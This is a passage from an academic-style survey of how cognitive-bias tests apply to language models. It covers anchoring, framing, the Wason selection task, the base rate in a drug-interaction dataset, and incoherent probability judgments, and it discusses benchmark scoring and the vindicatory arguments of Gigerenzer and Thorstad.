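Early studies gave models, all now obsolete, the questions psychologists had used on people. Binz and Schulz (2023) tested GPT-3 and found that it often did as well as people or better, but that small changes in wording could make it do much worse. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, compared seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. They gave each model twelve tasks, including the Linda problem, and repeated each one ten times.

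Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it resembled a typical human answer. GPT-4 gave a correct answer with correct reasoning 69% of the time. Most of the wrong answers did not match the human bias the question was designed to reveal. GPT-3.5 made the human error most often, in 22% of its answers, but it made other errors in 44%. The smallest Llama 2 model made other errors in 61%. The same model also answered the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the third. It wrote that keeping the first door would lose and switching would win, but concluded that the choice didn't matter.

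The models also gave different answers to the same question on different runs, sometimes correct and sometimes illogical. This is partly because a language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Developers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which removes most of the variation but also hides whether another token was nearly as probable. A user who asks once at the usual settings sees only one of the possible answers and cannot tell whether they conflict.

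### Scoring an anchoring question

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) measures biases on a larger scale, covering 30 that often appear in management research. The researchers wrote two templates for each bias, a control and a treatment, which usually differ only in a detail that tends to bias people. GPT-4o filled in each pair of templates five times for each of 200 management scenarios, producing 30,000 tests. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that could have affected the result.

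One item tests anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must set a budget for promoting a new service on social media. In the control version, the model is asked, "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" and given eleven options from 0% to 100%. In the treatment version, it is first asked, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" There is no correct budget, so neither answer is wrong by itself. A consistent gap between the answers to the two versions would show that mentioning 87% had an effect.

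In its commonest form, Malberg and colleagues' bias score is:

$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1-a_2)}{\max(a_1,a_2)}$$

Here a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answer shifted in the direction typical of people. Suppose a model chooses 30% in the control and 60% after the anchor. With k = −1, the score is 30/60, or 0.5.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reused 30 of these tests but scored them differently:

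$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

μ_T and μ_C are the average positions of the chosen option over ten treatment answers and ten control answers, and n is the number of options. Going from 30% to 60% is three steps out of a possible ten, so it scores 0.3. A change from 10% to 20% would score 0.5 on the first formula and only 0.1 on the second. One can't conclude that bias has fallen because a score on the second scale is lower than an older score on the first.

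The sign of the score also matters. A model that answers at random gives different answers to most pairs, but its positive and negative scores cancel out over many tests. Malberg and colleagues included a random chooser, which had an average score of about zero. When they ignored the signs, it averaged 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the real models. An unsigned score therefore mixes bias with randomness, and can make an erratic model look more biased than one with a strong, steady bias.

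### What the large batteries found

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases at temperature zero. The average score was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different ways. Anchoring was positive in 19 of the 20 models. Two biases were strongly reversed on average, including status-quo bias, where the models preferred change. Bias had no clear relationship with a model's size or general capability. The smallest model seemed unusually unbiased, but it had failed to choose an option in a third of its tests.

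In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases. They wrote 220 scenarios by hand with psychologists, made 25 variations of each, and wrote every variation at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. Because they ran some models at several temperatures, they collected more than 2.8 million responses. They scored each model's resistance to bias as one minus its share of biased answers. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the biased answer least often (17.8% of the time), and the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave it most often (57.3%).

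These percentages are harder to interpret than Malberg and colleagues' scores because they have no control condition. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, the user must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as framing bias, since the first succeeds 89% of the time. But a model that couldn't do the subtraction and guessed would choose the second surgeon half the time without any preference for positive wording. The large differences between models are more informative. On framing, o4-mini avoided the biased answer 94% of the time and Gemma 2 9B only 16%.

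*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four existing datasets, including Malberg and colleagues', and compared models' answers with and without a trigger for bias, such as an anchor or a sunk cost. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024. The triggers moved the average judgment by only 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, though that average covers several biases, whose effects may partly cancel out.

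The order of the options had a much larger effect. When the models compared two items, between 30% and 66% of their choices depended on which came first. On opinion questions they picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, against 37% expected by chance. A model that has no preference between two options can pick the first without being incoherent. But this is still a problem for someone who uses it to rank job applications, because the ranking would depend on the order in which the applications were presented.

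Telling a model to avoid a bias doesn't reliably reduce it. Huang and colleagues' debiasing prompts greatly reduced the preference for the first option but made the judgment biases slightly worse. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that biases reduced in one setting often return when the context changes.

Some items in these batteries don't test coherence. Knipper and colleagues offer a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. They count choosing the sure 100 as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average. But the axioms of rational choice don't require anyone to maximise their average winnings. Someone who values the first 100 coins far more than the next 100 can take the sure sum every time and still be consistent.

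Malberg and colleagues' loss-aversion test has a similar problem. Its two versions only swap the positions of the sure sum and the gamble, and a model counts as biased if it takes the sure sum both times. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers framing and the conjunction fallacy, but it also includes questionnaires on which a model rates its own self-reflection and motivation to think. Larger models scored as more rational overall, but a model could improve on the questionnaires without becoming more coherent. The best support for judging models by coherence therefore comes from paired questions in which nothing relevant changes.

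### Famous experiments in the training text

Textbooks present the Linda problem with the usual wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong, and a model may have learned either the answer or the explanation. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, use the term data contamination for cases where a model has seen the test items in training, so its answers may come from memory. *Machine Psychology* (2023) criticises many early studies for copying published questions word for word.

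New questions can help test whether a model's errors come from memory of the original ones. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a version of the Linda problem by Suri and colleagues, in which a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in a café. The model must say whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5 did worse than people on this version, so memory of the original problem can't fully explain its errors.

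Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for contamination more systematically. Each experiment used either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, alongside typical human results.

| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
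|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conformity test adapts an experiment by Solomon Asch in which several actors all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. The conformity figure is the share of answers that followed the actors. The framing figure is the difference between how often the model chose a sure outcome when the prompt described it as a gain and how often it did so when the prompt described it as a loss. An anchoring score of 1 means the model repeated the anchor. The sunk-cost figure is how much more often the model continued a failing project when the prompt mentioned money already spent.

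Conformity and framing appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In some conformity trials, the model stated the correct length and then went along with the group. It seems to have produced the result it associated with the name, although Bose notes that the name may have worked as an instruction. A study whose prompts named the experiment could have reported a strong human-like bias that wouldn't affect ordinary users. The framing result is limited because this model nearly always chose the sure option without the name, so framing had little room to make a difference. Bose also used only one scenario of each kind for framing, and tested only conformity on more than one model.

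### Wording and repetition

Results from new questions can still depend on wording, and *Machine Psychology* warns that slight changes to it can change a model's output significantly. Bose describes a 2026 study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models, which separated the uncertainty caused by wording from ordinary sampling error. For most of the biases, wording caused more uncertainty than sampling did, and many effects failed a strict test across different versions of the question.

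Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts raised average resistance to availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind) from 72% to 87%. But resistance to overattribution (explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances) fell from 67% to as low as 52%.

An advocate of coherence can reply that a model is incoherent if irrelevant wording changes its answer, whichever wording the tester chose. This supports the claim that models are inconsistent, but not the claim that a model has a particular bias of a particular size. If rewording a question moves the answer as much as adding an anchor does, the anchor has no special effect.

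Running a model on the Linda problem 100 times tests one system on one question, whereas giving the problem to 100 students tests 100 people. More runs make the estimate for that question more precise but provide no evidence about other questions or models. Kraishan therefore treated each question, rather than each run, as an independent observation, which left only five observations per bias despite 12,350 calls to the models.

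In studies of false consensus, people state a preference and then overestimate how many others share it. Bose found that this experiment fails when the participants are many copies of one model. Nearly all the copies had the same preference, so estimates that would have been reasonable for a human group were 4 to 19 percentage points too low. These underestimates show only that copies of a model are more alike than people are, not that models have the reverse of the human bias.

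A single model is easier to test for coherence than a group of people, though. In many framing experiments, each person sees only one version of the question, so the groups can differ without anyone contradicting themselves. A model can answer both versions in separate conversations that start from the same state, so its first answer can't affect its second. If its average answers to the two versions differ reliably, the model itself is inconsistent.

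### Which results survive

Kraishan's tests are a useful check on the older results because they used seven models from 2025 or later, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3, and averaged over repeated answers. All seven models still moved towards the anchor, with an average score of 0.163, or about 16 percentage points on the budget scale. Framing also still changed the answers, but with an average score of −0.336, in the opposite direction from people. Malberg and colleagues had found the human direction in older models. There is therefore better evidence that framing affects models than that it affects them in the same way as people, and a test for only the human pattern would miss the newer models' inconsistency.

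Bose found essentially no sunk-cost effects, Pagliaro found weak ones at most, and Kraishan's models leaned slightly the other way. Kraishan's largest reversal was on loss aversion, with a score of −0.586, but this is weak evidence of incoherence because a model that consistently preferred the gamble with the higher average payoff would also get a negative score. Huang and colleagues found a very large preference for whichever option comes first, but they tested only models from 2024.

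The reasoning models Kraishan tested were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of an anchor. But the models reasoned only briefly, usually for fewer than 2,000 tokens. Knipper and colleagues had found that reasoning models resisted framing better, but not the other biases. *Behavioral Economics of AI* reports that advanced models are often rational about beliefs but more human-like in their preferences.

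Anchoring is the best-supported human-like bias, but some of it may be rational. Bose's model ignored the anchor when it could answer the question without it, and copied the anchor when the quantity was invented. In the second case the anchor was the only number available, and Bose suggests that using it may have been reasonable. The same may be true of the budget question. Malberg and colleagues' software generated the 87%, but nothing available to the model showed that, and a real manager asked about spending more than 87% might reasonably infer that high figures were normal. A test that stated that the number was random would help to settle whether the model's answer was an error or a reasonable use of limited information.

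## The case for judging models by fit to their environment

When a model playing a marketing manager moves its budget towards a number in the question, it may be making sensible use of the only clue it has. Defending the model this way is a vindicatory argument, which claims that an alleged bias is a reasonable response once we properly understand the task and the norm. Psychologists and philosophers developed such arguments to defend human judgment, and they began by doubting that coherence norms apply to every decision.

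### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage limited the axioms of rational choice to small worlds such as lotteries, and the economist Ken Binmore calls anything beyond that limit a large world. Savage gave two examples of situations too large for the axioms, planning a picnic and playing chess. Someone planning a picnic can't list everything that might happen, a problem Gigerenzer calls uncertainty. A chess player knows the rules completely, but there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for any person or machine to compare. Gigerenzer calls this problem intractability. He argues that the axioms can't tell anyone how to decide when either problem is present, which is usually the case in medicine and finance.

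Checking for coherence can be intractable. Ranking n options by preference takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons if every pair is compared. That was 45 for the ten websites in 1992, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for the billion or so in 2016. Gigerenzer concludes that complete coherence can't be a duty, because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. This is a good argument against requiring all of a model's answers to be consistent, but not against faulting a contradiction between two answers that a tester has put side by side.

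Gigerenzer also doubts that incoherence does people much harm. With the psychologists Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig, he searched more than 100 studies of intransitive preferences and found no case in which anyone had turned a person into a money pump. Of more than 1,000 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether the reversals did any harm, and the reversals largely disappeared once people received financial feedback or someone traded against them. Gigerenzer accepts that this lack of evidence doesn't show that incoherence is harmless. The findings are also less reassuring about language models, because a model that handles each offer in a new conversation can't learn from its earlier losses.

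The positive argument is that simple rules can predict better than complex ones in a large world. Some managers use a "hiatus heuristic", which counts a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. In a 2008 study, this rule predicted future purchases more accurately than a standard statistical model that used the same information and more. The usual explanation divides a method's expected error into three parts:

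$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

"Bias" here is a statistical term for the gap between a method's average estimate and the true value. Variance is how much the estimates differ from one sample of data to another. Suppose the true value is 100. Leaving noise aside, a fixed rule that always answers 95 has an expected squared error of 25. A flexible method that is right on average, but whose estimates have a variance of 100, has an expected squared error of 100. If the flexible method is a simple average, 100 times as much data would reduce its error to 1, well below the fixed rule's 25.

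Gigerenzer notes that complex methods can lose their disadvantage when samples are very large. Language models are pretrained on trillions of tokens, so this defence of simple methods suits a person judging from a few cases better than a model answering questions on a common subject. It may still apply to tasks that rarely appear in the pretraining text.

His remarks about AI make a slightly different distinction. The notes to his interview with El Podcast list chess and translation as areas where AI works, under what he calls the stable world principle. Chess is intractable, but its rules never change, so a program can become good at it through experience without comparing every possible game. When a model gives investment advice, however, the future may not resemble the text it was trained on.

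### Natural frequencies and the testing of models

Gigerenzer's best-known practical proposal is to change how people receive statistical information. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, a test detects 90% of cases, and it gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. The probability that someone with a positive result is ill follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.09}\approx 0.092$$

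Most people find it hard to work out from probabilities how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it. Natural frequencies present the same facts as counts. Of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and nine of those ten test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive, so nine of the roughly 98 people with positive results are ill. The counts already include the rarity of the disease, which leaves less arithmetic to do. Gigerenzer and the psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that this format substantially improved students' reasoning, and Gigerenzer later reported the same for physicians.

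An advocate of coherence can accept these results and still object that both versions are the same problem, so anyone who answers them differently is inconsistent. Gigerenzer would reply that the percentage version tests how well people handle an unfamiliar notation more than how well they reason. Both sides can agree that a doctor should use the counts.

In *Moving LLM evaluation forward*, Polonioli (2025) applies this debate to how language models are tested. Polonioli argues that most benchmarks measure correspondence, because they compare a model's answers with known facts. They don't detect when a model contradicts itself or gives an answer that doesn't follow from its stated reasons. Polonioli therefore proposes a large benchmark for coherence, which could distinguish a right answer reached by bad reasoning from a consistent but false one. Sets of paired questions, such as Malberg and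 colleagues', test some aspects of coherence, but they don't check whether an answer follows from the reasoning.

Polonioli also wants tests to resemble a model's intended use and to measure speed and cost as well as accuracy. In customer support, an immediate answer can be more useful than a slightly better one that arrives late. On this view, better prompts and access to relevant documents help models much as natural frequencies help people, by changing the task rather than the reasoner. But Polonioli's evidence for natural frequencies comes from people, and a reasoning model that can write out Bayes' rule may not benefit from easier arithmetic. More realistic questions don't always help models either. When Knipper and colleagues used more detailed prompts, availability bias fell but overattribution rose.

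### Judging a model as if it were a person

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed vindicatory case for language models in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. He uses "bias" to mean a violation of a norm that a reasoner really ought to follow. This creates a difficulty because many philosophers doubt that such norms apply to language models, which may lack consciousness, understanding and control over their actions.

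Thorstad's solution is a surrogate account, which counts a model's behavior as a cognitive bias if the same behavior would be one in a human. In a classic experiment, people saw a list of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous actors, and later remembered it as containing more women than men. When a model makes the same mistake in similar conditions, whether it is a bias or a reasonable response depends on which it is in people.

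The account is a fair basis for answering researchers who test models with questions designed for people, because they have already assumed that human norms apply. Someone who thinks models are subject to different norms should reject both the accusation and the defence. But vindicatory arguments often depend on facts about people, such as their limited time and memory. Thorstad suggests that some of the differences between people and models favour models. Critics have objected that people can't perform the calculations that certain defences attribute to them, and a model may have enough computing power to do so. However, that power can also make a model's errors harder to defend. A rough estimate is reasonable for someone who would need all afternoon to find the exact answer, but less so for a system that could find it in seconds.

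Models also have some biases that can't be defended by pointing to a defence of the same bias in people. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models that answered questions about moral dilemmas had a systematic yes–no bias that people did not. If a model leans towards "no" both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to refrain, its advice depends on the form of the question. This would still be a bias on the surrogate account, since we would fault a person who did the same.

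### Four cards

Thorstad's first case is the selection task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and each has another value on its hidden side. The participant chooses which cards to turn over to test the rule that if one side of a card is an ace, the other side is a two. Only an ace paired with something other than a two would break the rule, so the logical answer is the ace and the seven. The two doesn't need to be turned over because the rule holds whatever is behind it. Fewer than 10% of people choose correctly, and a common choice is the ace and the two.

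In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people treat the cards as evidence about a general connection. On one hypothesis, every ace has a two behind it. On the other, the two sides are unrelated. A good card to turn is one that can be expected to remove much of the uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Oaksford and Chater measure this uncertainty by its entropy:

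$$H = -\sum_i P(h_i)\log_2 P(h_i)$$

Here P(hᵢ) is the probability of each hypothesis. Entropy is one bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. A card's expected information gain is the entropy before turning it minus the average entropy afterwards.

Call the ace p and the two q, and suppose that P(p) = 0.1 and P(q) = 0.2 on both hypotheses, which start at even odds. If the rule holds, the other side of the ace is certainly a two, and if the sides are unrelated it is a two 20% of the time. Overall, a two appears 60% of the time. It makes the rule a 5 to 1 favourite, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Any other value disproves the rule and leaves none. The average left over is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the expected gain is 0.61. The same calculation gives the other rows:

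| Card turned | Possible find | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if the sides are unrelated | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ace (p) | Two | 100% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Two (q) | Ace | 50% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Seven (not-q) | Ace | 0% | 10% | 0.05 |
| King (not-p) | Two | 11% | 20% | 0.01 |

The seven would disprove the rule only 5% of the time, and would otherwise provide almost no information. An ace behind the two would be good evidence for the rule, though not proof. The two cards in the supposedly wrong choice are therefore the most informative ones.

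This result depends on p and q being rare, which Oaksford and Chater think is normal because most things have many alternatives. With P(p) = 0.4 and P(q) = 0.6, the ace and the seven would each provide 0.24 bits of information and the other two cards 0.05 each, so the logical answer would also be the most informative.

The defence also changes the question. Wason asked participants to choose only the cards they would have to turn over to find out whether the experimenter was lying, and nobody ever has to turn over the two to find that out. Thorstad acknowledges that the defence works only if people may legitimately read an "if" sentence as a claim about probability.

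### Does the defence fit the models?

Thorstad relies on an experiment by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), reported in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. In Thorstad's account, the language model Chinchilla chose the logical pair no more than about half the time, and at most 20% of the time in many conditions. It often turned over the q card. Thorstad thinks this roughly matches the information-gain explanation. But the model had to choose exactly two cards, and random choices would produce the logical pair one time in six and include the q card half the time. Scores near 20% are therefore weak evidence of skilled reasoning about probability.

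The explanation fits models' errors less well than people's. Lampinen and colleagues found that models chose the p and q pair less often than people did, and more often chose not-p, the king in the example, which has almost no information value. The errors depended partly on how the researchers scored the answers, which weakens this comparison. Some models' errors looked more human when the researchers didn't correct for how probable each answer was as text.

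Newer models fit the explanation even less. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models 80 problems with arbitrary rules. Without worked examples, the four reasoning models gave exactly the logical answer on 40% to 70% of the problems. On the 20 rules without negation, each of these four turned over not-q at least 65% of the time and q at most 10% of the time, whereas information gain with rare properties predicts that they would choose q more often than not-q. The four models also turned over not-p on 10% to 40% of these problems. The prompt included an instruction not to turn over more cards than necessary, which favours a logical reading of the task. The models seem to have adopted that reading and then made logical mistakes.

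Thorstad is probably right that models can understand the logical version of the task, though the evidence from Chinchilla is weaker than the paper suggests. Thorstad describes five rounds of pretraining that rewarded logical answers, but Lampinen and colleagues describe putting worked examples in the prompt, which improved accuracy only mildly overall and did not remove the influence of a problem's content. Later results from reasoning models are better support, but they also weaken the defence, because a model that takes the question as logic can't be excused by saying it was answering a different question.

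People and models do better when the rule is a familiar social one, such as "If they are drinking alcohol, then they must be 21 or older". In Abe and colleagues' tests, the larger gpt-oss model's accuracy rose from 70% on arbitrary rules to 100% on rules about obligations and prohibitions. An ecological account would predict this, since people often have to check whether someone is breaking such a rule but seldom check arbitrary pairs of symbols.

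Thorstad also argues from the similarity between people and models. If very different systems make the same apparent mistake, each may have found a good solution to the same problem. This inference requires the systems to be independent, but models learn from what people write. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied human errors, or that they may reason best about believable situations because most of the text they predict describes them. Only the second explanation would support Thorstad's argument.

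### Drug interactions and the prior

The second case, like the list of actresses and actors, illustrates availability bias. In 2023, Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to classify descriptions of pairs of drugs using five labels, four for different kinds of interaction and one, "negative", for no interaction. In the dataset, 85.2% of the pairs were negative. Lin and Ng then replaced all the medical terms in the test sentences with "N/A". They reasoned that because "N/A" gives no information about the drugs, an unbiased model would use each label 20% of the time. Their bias score is the distance from 20%.

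Thorstad rejects this norm. A model that has learned that most drug pairs don't interact should predict that an unfamiliar pair probably doesn't either. The 20% figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If Lin and Ng had combined the four kinds of interaction into one, their unbiased model would have answered "negative" 50% of the time, with no new information about the drugs. This objection is strong, and it doesn't require a more lenient standard for models, because ignoring a known base rate would violate Bayes' rule.

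The results are less favourable to Thorstad's reading of what GPT-3 did. Adding the 20% back to the bias scores gives the share of test sentences that the model called negative:

| Training examples | Classified as negative |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 67% |
| 25,296 | 72% |

Thorstad says the tendency increases with the amount of training and that, if anything, the model relied too little on its prior knowledge. The share does rise over the last three rows and stays below 85%. But the model went well above the base rate with 100 examples and fell back by 38 percentage points with 1,000, which would be unexpected from a reasoner steadily learning a base rate.

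It is also unclear that 85% would have been the right answer. A sentence such as "Patients taking N/A should avoid N/A" still suggests an interaction after the drug names are removed. The base rate in a set of research texts may also differ from the one in a pharmacy, where people often ask about two drugs because they already suspect a problem. *Metacognitive Myopia in LLMs* (2024) attributes models' biases partly to using samples without asking how they came about. Thorstad has shown that Lin and Ng used the wrong norm, which is enough to reject their charge of bias but doesn't establish that the model's answers were rational.

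### Misleading code

The third case is anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman had people spin a wheel and then estimate how many African countries belonged to the United Nations, and the estimates moved towards the number on the wheel. They suggested that people start at the anchor and adjust too little. Thorstad replies that later studies found little evidence of this process in such experiments, and that many anchors outside the laboratory are informative. A buyer, for example, can learn something about a house's value from its asking price. People therefore show an anchoring bias only when they misuse an anchor, not whenever it influences them. The number on the wheel carried no information about the answer, so the original result remains hard to excuse, whatever process produced it.

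In 2022, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt tested two code-writing models, Codex and CodeGen, for anchoring. They used 164 programming problems, each with a function's name, an English description of the function and examples of correct results. Before each problem they placed another version of the function, which began with up to eight lines of a correct solution and ended with plausible but wrong lines, such as an instruction to print a value instead of returning it. The models' accuracy fell significantly, and their answers often repeated the wrong lines.

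Thorstad argues that this code was relevant, since it resembled a correct solution and sometimes contained the beginning of one. The models had also learned mostly from helpful prompts, so it was reasonable for them to treat the code as helpful. Jones and Steinhardt would have to show that the models relied on the code too much, and Thorstad says they did not try to show this.

The drop in accuracy is some evidence of that. The prompt contained a description and examples that conflicted with the wrong lines, so a programmer who read all of it would have had grounds to reject them. In the budget question, by contrast, nothing showed that 87% was a bad guide. Thorstad's argument explains why a model would consult the earlier code, but not why the code should outweigh a direct statement of what the function must do. It is also less safe to assume that prompts are helpful when a model reads files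 and web pages written by strangers.

### When a defence excuses everything

Kahneman complained in 1981 that his critics recognised only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Keith Stanovich and Richard West later called such critics Panglossian, after Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Thorstad rejects the label and says that rebutting three accusations of bias leaves all the others to be examined.

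Almost any answer is reasonable given some set of prior beliefs and some purpose. Thorstad points out that every system performs well in some environments and badly in others. If a model's defenders could choose the environment to judge it by after seeing its answer, they would never have to admit an error.

Gigerenzer has rules that guard against this, although he wrote them for theories of heuristics and uses them to criticise Kahneman and Tversky. A theory should be a precise model instead of a vague label, compete against the best alternatives, and predict new results instead of fitting old ones. Oaksford and Chater's explanation satisfies these rules well when applied to people. It predicts that choices will change with the frequencies of p and q, and Thorstad cites experiments in which they did. For models, a tester could state the frequencies in the prompt and see whether the choice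 moves from the two to the seven as aces and twos become common. A tester could also check the defence of the code-writing models by warning a model that certain lines are wrong. If it kept copying them, its reliance on prompts being helpful would no longer excuse the error.

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) accepted that at least one bias is real. The post discusses a study in which Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller gave language models Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One version of the problem says how many people each of two programmes would save, and the other says how many would die. The models' preferences changed with the wording, as people's do. Thorstad concluded that the evidence for this framing effect was good and that the effect was undesirable, and used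 the term "anti-Panglossian meliorism" for the general willingness to admit well-supported biases and try to reduce them. The later version of the paper lists framing only as one of the alleged biases that still need assessment.

Someone could also defend framing effects. A doctor who mentions survival instead of death may be hinting that the outlook is good, and a patient could reasonably take the hint. This would justify a shift towards the positively described option, but not the behaviour of the newer models in Kraishan's tests, whose answers moved the other way.

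## Whether incoherent probability estimates cost accuracy

Arguments about framing tend to go unresolved because it is hard to measure how much a doctor's hint helps a patient. Probability estimates are easier to assess. When a model's estimates contradict one another, we can calculate how much the contradiction reduces their accuracy, and whether the tendency that produced it makes the estimates better or worse.

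### Probabilistic identities

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now obsolete. They wrote 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics, technology and the economy. For each pair, A and B, the models estimated the probability of each event alone and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". Each estimate had a separate prompt.

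Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into probabilistic identities, which are sums of probability judgments that must equal zero if the judgments are coherent. One of them is:

$$Z = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

If 30% of days are rainy and another 20% are cold but not rainy, then 50% are rainy or cold, and Z is zero.

In people, the average value of an identity depends on how many terms it adds and how many it subtracts, whereas errors that were as often too high as too low would average out to zero in any identity. The sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which adds two terms and subtracts two, averages close to zero. Identities with one extra added term, like Z, average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as far above. All four models showed this pattern. The larger model in each family deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

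A model that answered 0.5 to every question would also produce the pattern, averaging 0.5 for one extra term and 1 for two. The four models did not do this, since their answers varied between events and between repetitions of the same question, but a milder pull towards 0.5 would explain the results. Psychologists had already proposed two causes for such a pull in people.

### Noise, or a correction for small samples

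Fintan Costello and Paul Watts attribute the pull to noise. In their account, people judge a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened, but they misread each case with probability d. If the event's true probability is P, the share of cases they count is:

$$(1-d)P + d(1-P) = (1-2d)P + d$$

A rare event has many more non-occurrences than occurrences, so more non-occurrences are misread as occurrences than the reverse, and the estimate is too high. The opposite imbalance makes the estimate for a very common event too low.

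Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that the pull is a sensible correction. Someone at a village fair who has seen one throw at a coconut, and seen it hit, shouldn't conclude that every throw hits. In their model, a person recalls or imagines N cases, of which S contain the event, and then adds β imaginary cases of each outcome:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

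With β = 1, the single successful throw gives an estimate of two thirds instead of 100%. Bayes' rule gives the same estimate when combined with a prior belief about which probabilities are common. β = 1 means every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and a smaller β means probabilities near 0 or 1 are more likely.

If the person's underlying probability for the event is θ, S will be Nθ on average, so the mean estimate is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β). Substituting this for each term of Z gives:

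$$E[Z] = \frac{N\,(\theta_{A}+\theta_{B\text{ and not }A}-\theta_{A\text{ or }B})}{N+2\beta} + \frac{\beta+\beta-\beta}{N+2\beta} = \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

The first fraction is zero because the underlying probabilities are coherent. In the second, two βs are added and one is subtracted, which leaves one β. If N = 10, β = 1 and the underlying probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, then the average estimates are 0.333, 0.25 and 0.5, and Z is 0.083.

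The two accounts predict the same averages whenever d = β/(N + 2β), which is one twelfth in this example. The identities therefore can't show whether the estimates come from a faulty memory or a reasonable correction. The accounts' predictions differ for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In two experiments with people, Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian Sampler predicted average conditional judgments better than the other account did.

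Zhu and Griffiths did not ask the models for conditional probabilities. They favour the Bayesian Sampler on theoretical grounds, because next-word prediction can be described as Bayesian inference about the unobserved process that generated the text. They present this link as a conjecture, and their derivation assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is doubtful for words in a sentence.

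Later models fit both accounts less well. A symmetric pull towards 50% should leave the estimates for a statement and its negation adding up to 1 on average, but make those for three mutually exclusive options add up to more than 1. Li, He and Li (2026) checked these sums in *Beyond Calibration*, using 160 items with exactly three possible labels each. They tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's three estimates added up to 1.14 on average, in line with the prediction. When the researchers took Qwen's estimates from its next-token probabilities for "yes" and "no", a statement and its negation added up to only 0.74, and the three labels to 0.71. A pull towards 50% can't produce totals that low. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out as text, the total for a statement and its negation was 1.05, so whether it was above or below 1 depended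 on how the researchers obtained the estimates.

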